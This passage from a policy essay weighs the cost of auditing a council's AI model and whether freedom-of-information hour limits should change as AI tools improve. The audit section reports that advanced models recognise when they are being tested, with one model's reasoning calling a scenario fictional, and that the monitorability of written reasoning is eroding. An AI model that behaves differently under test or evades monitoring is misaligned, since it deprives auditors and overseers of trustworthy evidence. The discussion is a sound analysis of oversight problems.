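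### What could make audits more expensive?

An audit describes the version of a model that the auditor tested. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that rapid progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee the most advanced systems. A similar problem can arise with a less advanced model if its provider updates it often.

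Suppose the software company updates the council's model every month. At the invented prices used earlier, an auditor spends £80,000 on preparation and £1,280 on running 12,800 tests. If the same tests work on every version, repeating them monthly costs about £15,000 a year on top of the preparation. If each update changes so much that the auditor has to start again, twelve audits cost about £975,000. The company can keep the cost near the lower figure by keeping the interface unchanged and running the auditor's tests before each release.

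Auditing real decisions is a bigger problem. With monthly updates, each version would score only about five of the council's 60 minority applicants a year, too few to show how that version treats them. The auditor would have to rerun saved applications or invent new ones instead.

Those artificial cases are less useful if the system can tell that it is being tested. Ordinary software can detect a test if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars and emissions tests, but advanced AI models can recognise tests without being instructed to. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being evaluated to nearly the level of American models in a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional.

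A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would, but the auditor has to show that it does, which is extra work. If the council used an AI agent to assess applications, 12,800 forms that differed only in ethnicity would look suspicious. The auditor would need more varied and realistic forms, and would want to compare the results with real decisions, which a small council would again take years to accumulate.

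Reading the agent's written reasoning is a cheaper way to look for this kind of behaviour, but it may become less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let people or other AI systems monitor a model are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

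*Loss of Oversight*, an earlier report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, had predicted this. They interviewed 25 experts and examined five sources of evidence about a model, including its behaviour, its written reasoning and its internal workings. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless developers acted to preserve them. An auditor who could no longer rely on a model's behaviour and written reasoning would have to pay for access to its internal workings, which companies are less willing to give.

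These findings concern the most advanced models, especially agents that carry out long tasks. A conventional scoring model that calculates 0.38 from an income and a rent will give the same score whether or not the applicant is real. The council can therefore avoid most of this expense by not using an advanced agent where a simpler model would do.

### Should a limit based on hours fall as tools improve?

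Suppose AI tools made searching government records four times faster. A ministry's 24-hour limit would then cover work that used to take 96 hours. If Parliament cut the limit to six hours, people could get about the same information as before and the government would keep the whole saving. If it left the limit alone, requesters would get answers to questions that now take too long to answer within the limit.

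The case for cutting it is that tools also make requests easier to write. If each answer took a quarter of the time but departments received four times as many requests, their total workload would be the same. The government may legitimately decide how much staff time to spend answering them.

But a lower limit would be harshest where the tools had not arrived. An authority that still searched by hand could refuse anything that took more than six hours, which is slightly less than the average request to central government took in the 2011 survey. (That average probably includes some tasks that don't count towards the limit.)

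It seems better to keep the 24-hour limit for now but change how tribunals count the hours. They could ask how long the search would take an authority of that size using ordinary tools, instead of accepting the authority's existing methods. Surridge's request might then have fallen within the limit. A parish council with one part-time clerk would need more leeway than a ministry, and tribunals would need guidance on which tools count as ordinary to keep appeals from becoming disputes about software.

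Before it changes the number, the government could also measure how long requests now take. The 2011 survey is too old to show whether AI has saved officials any time.
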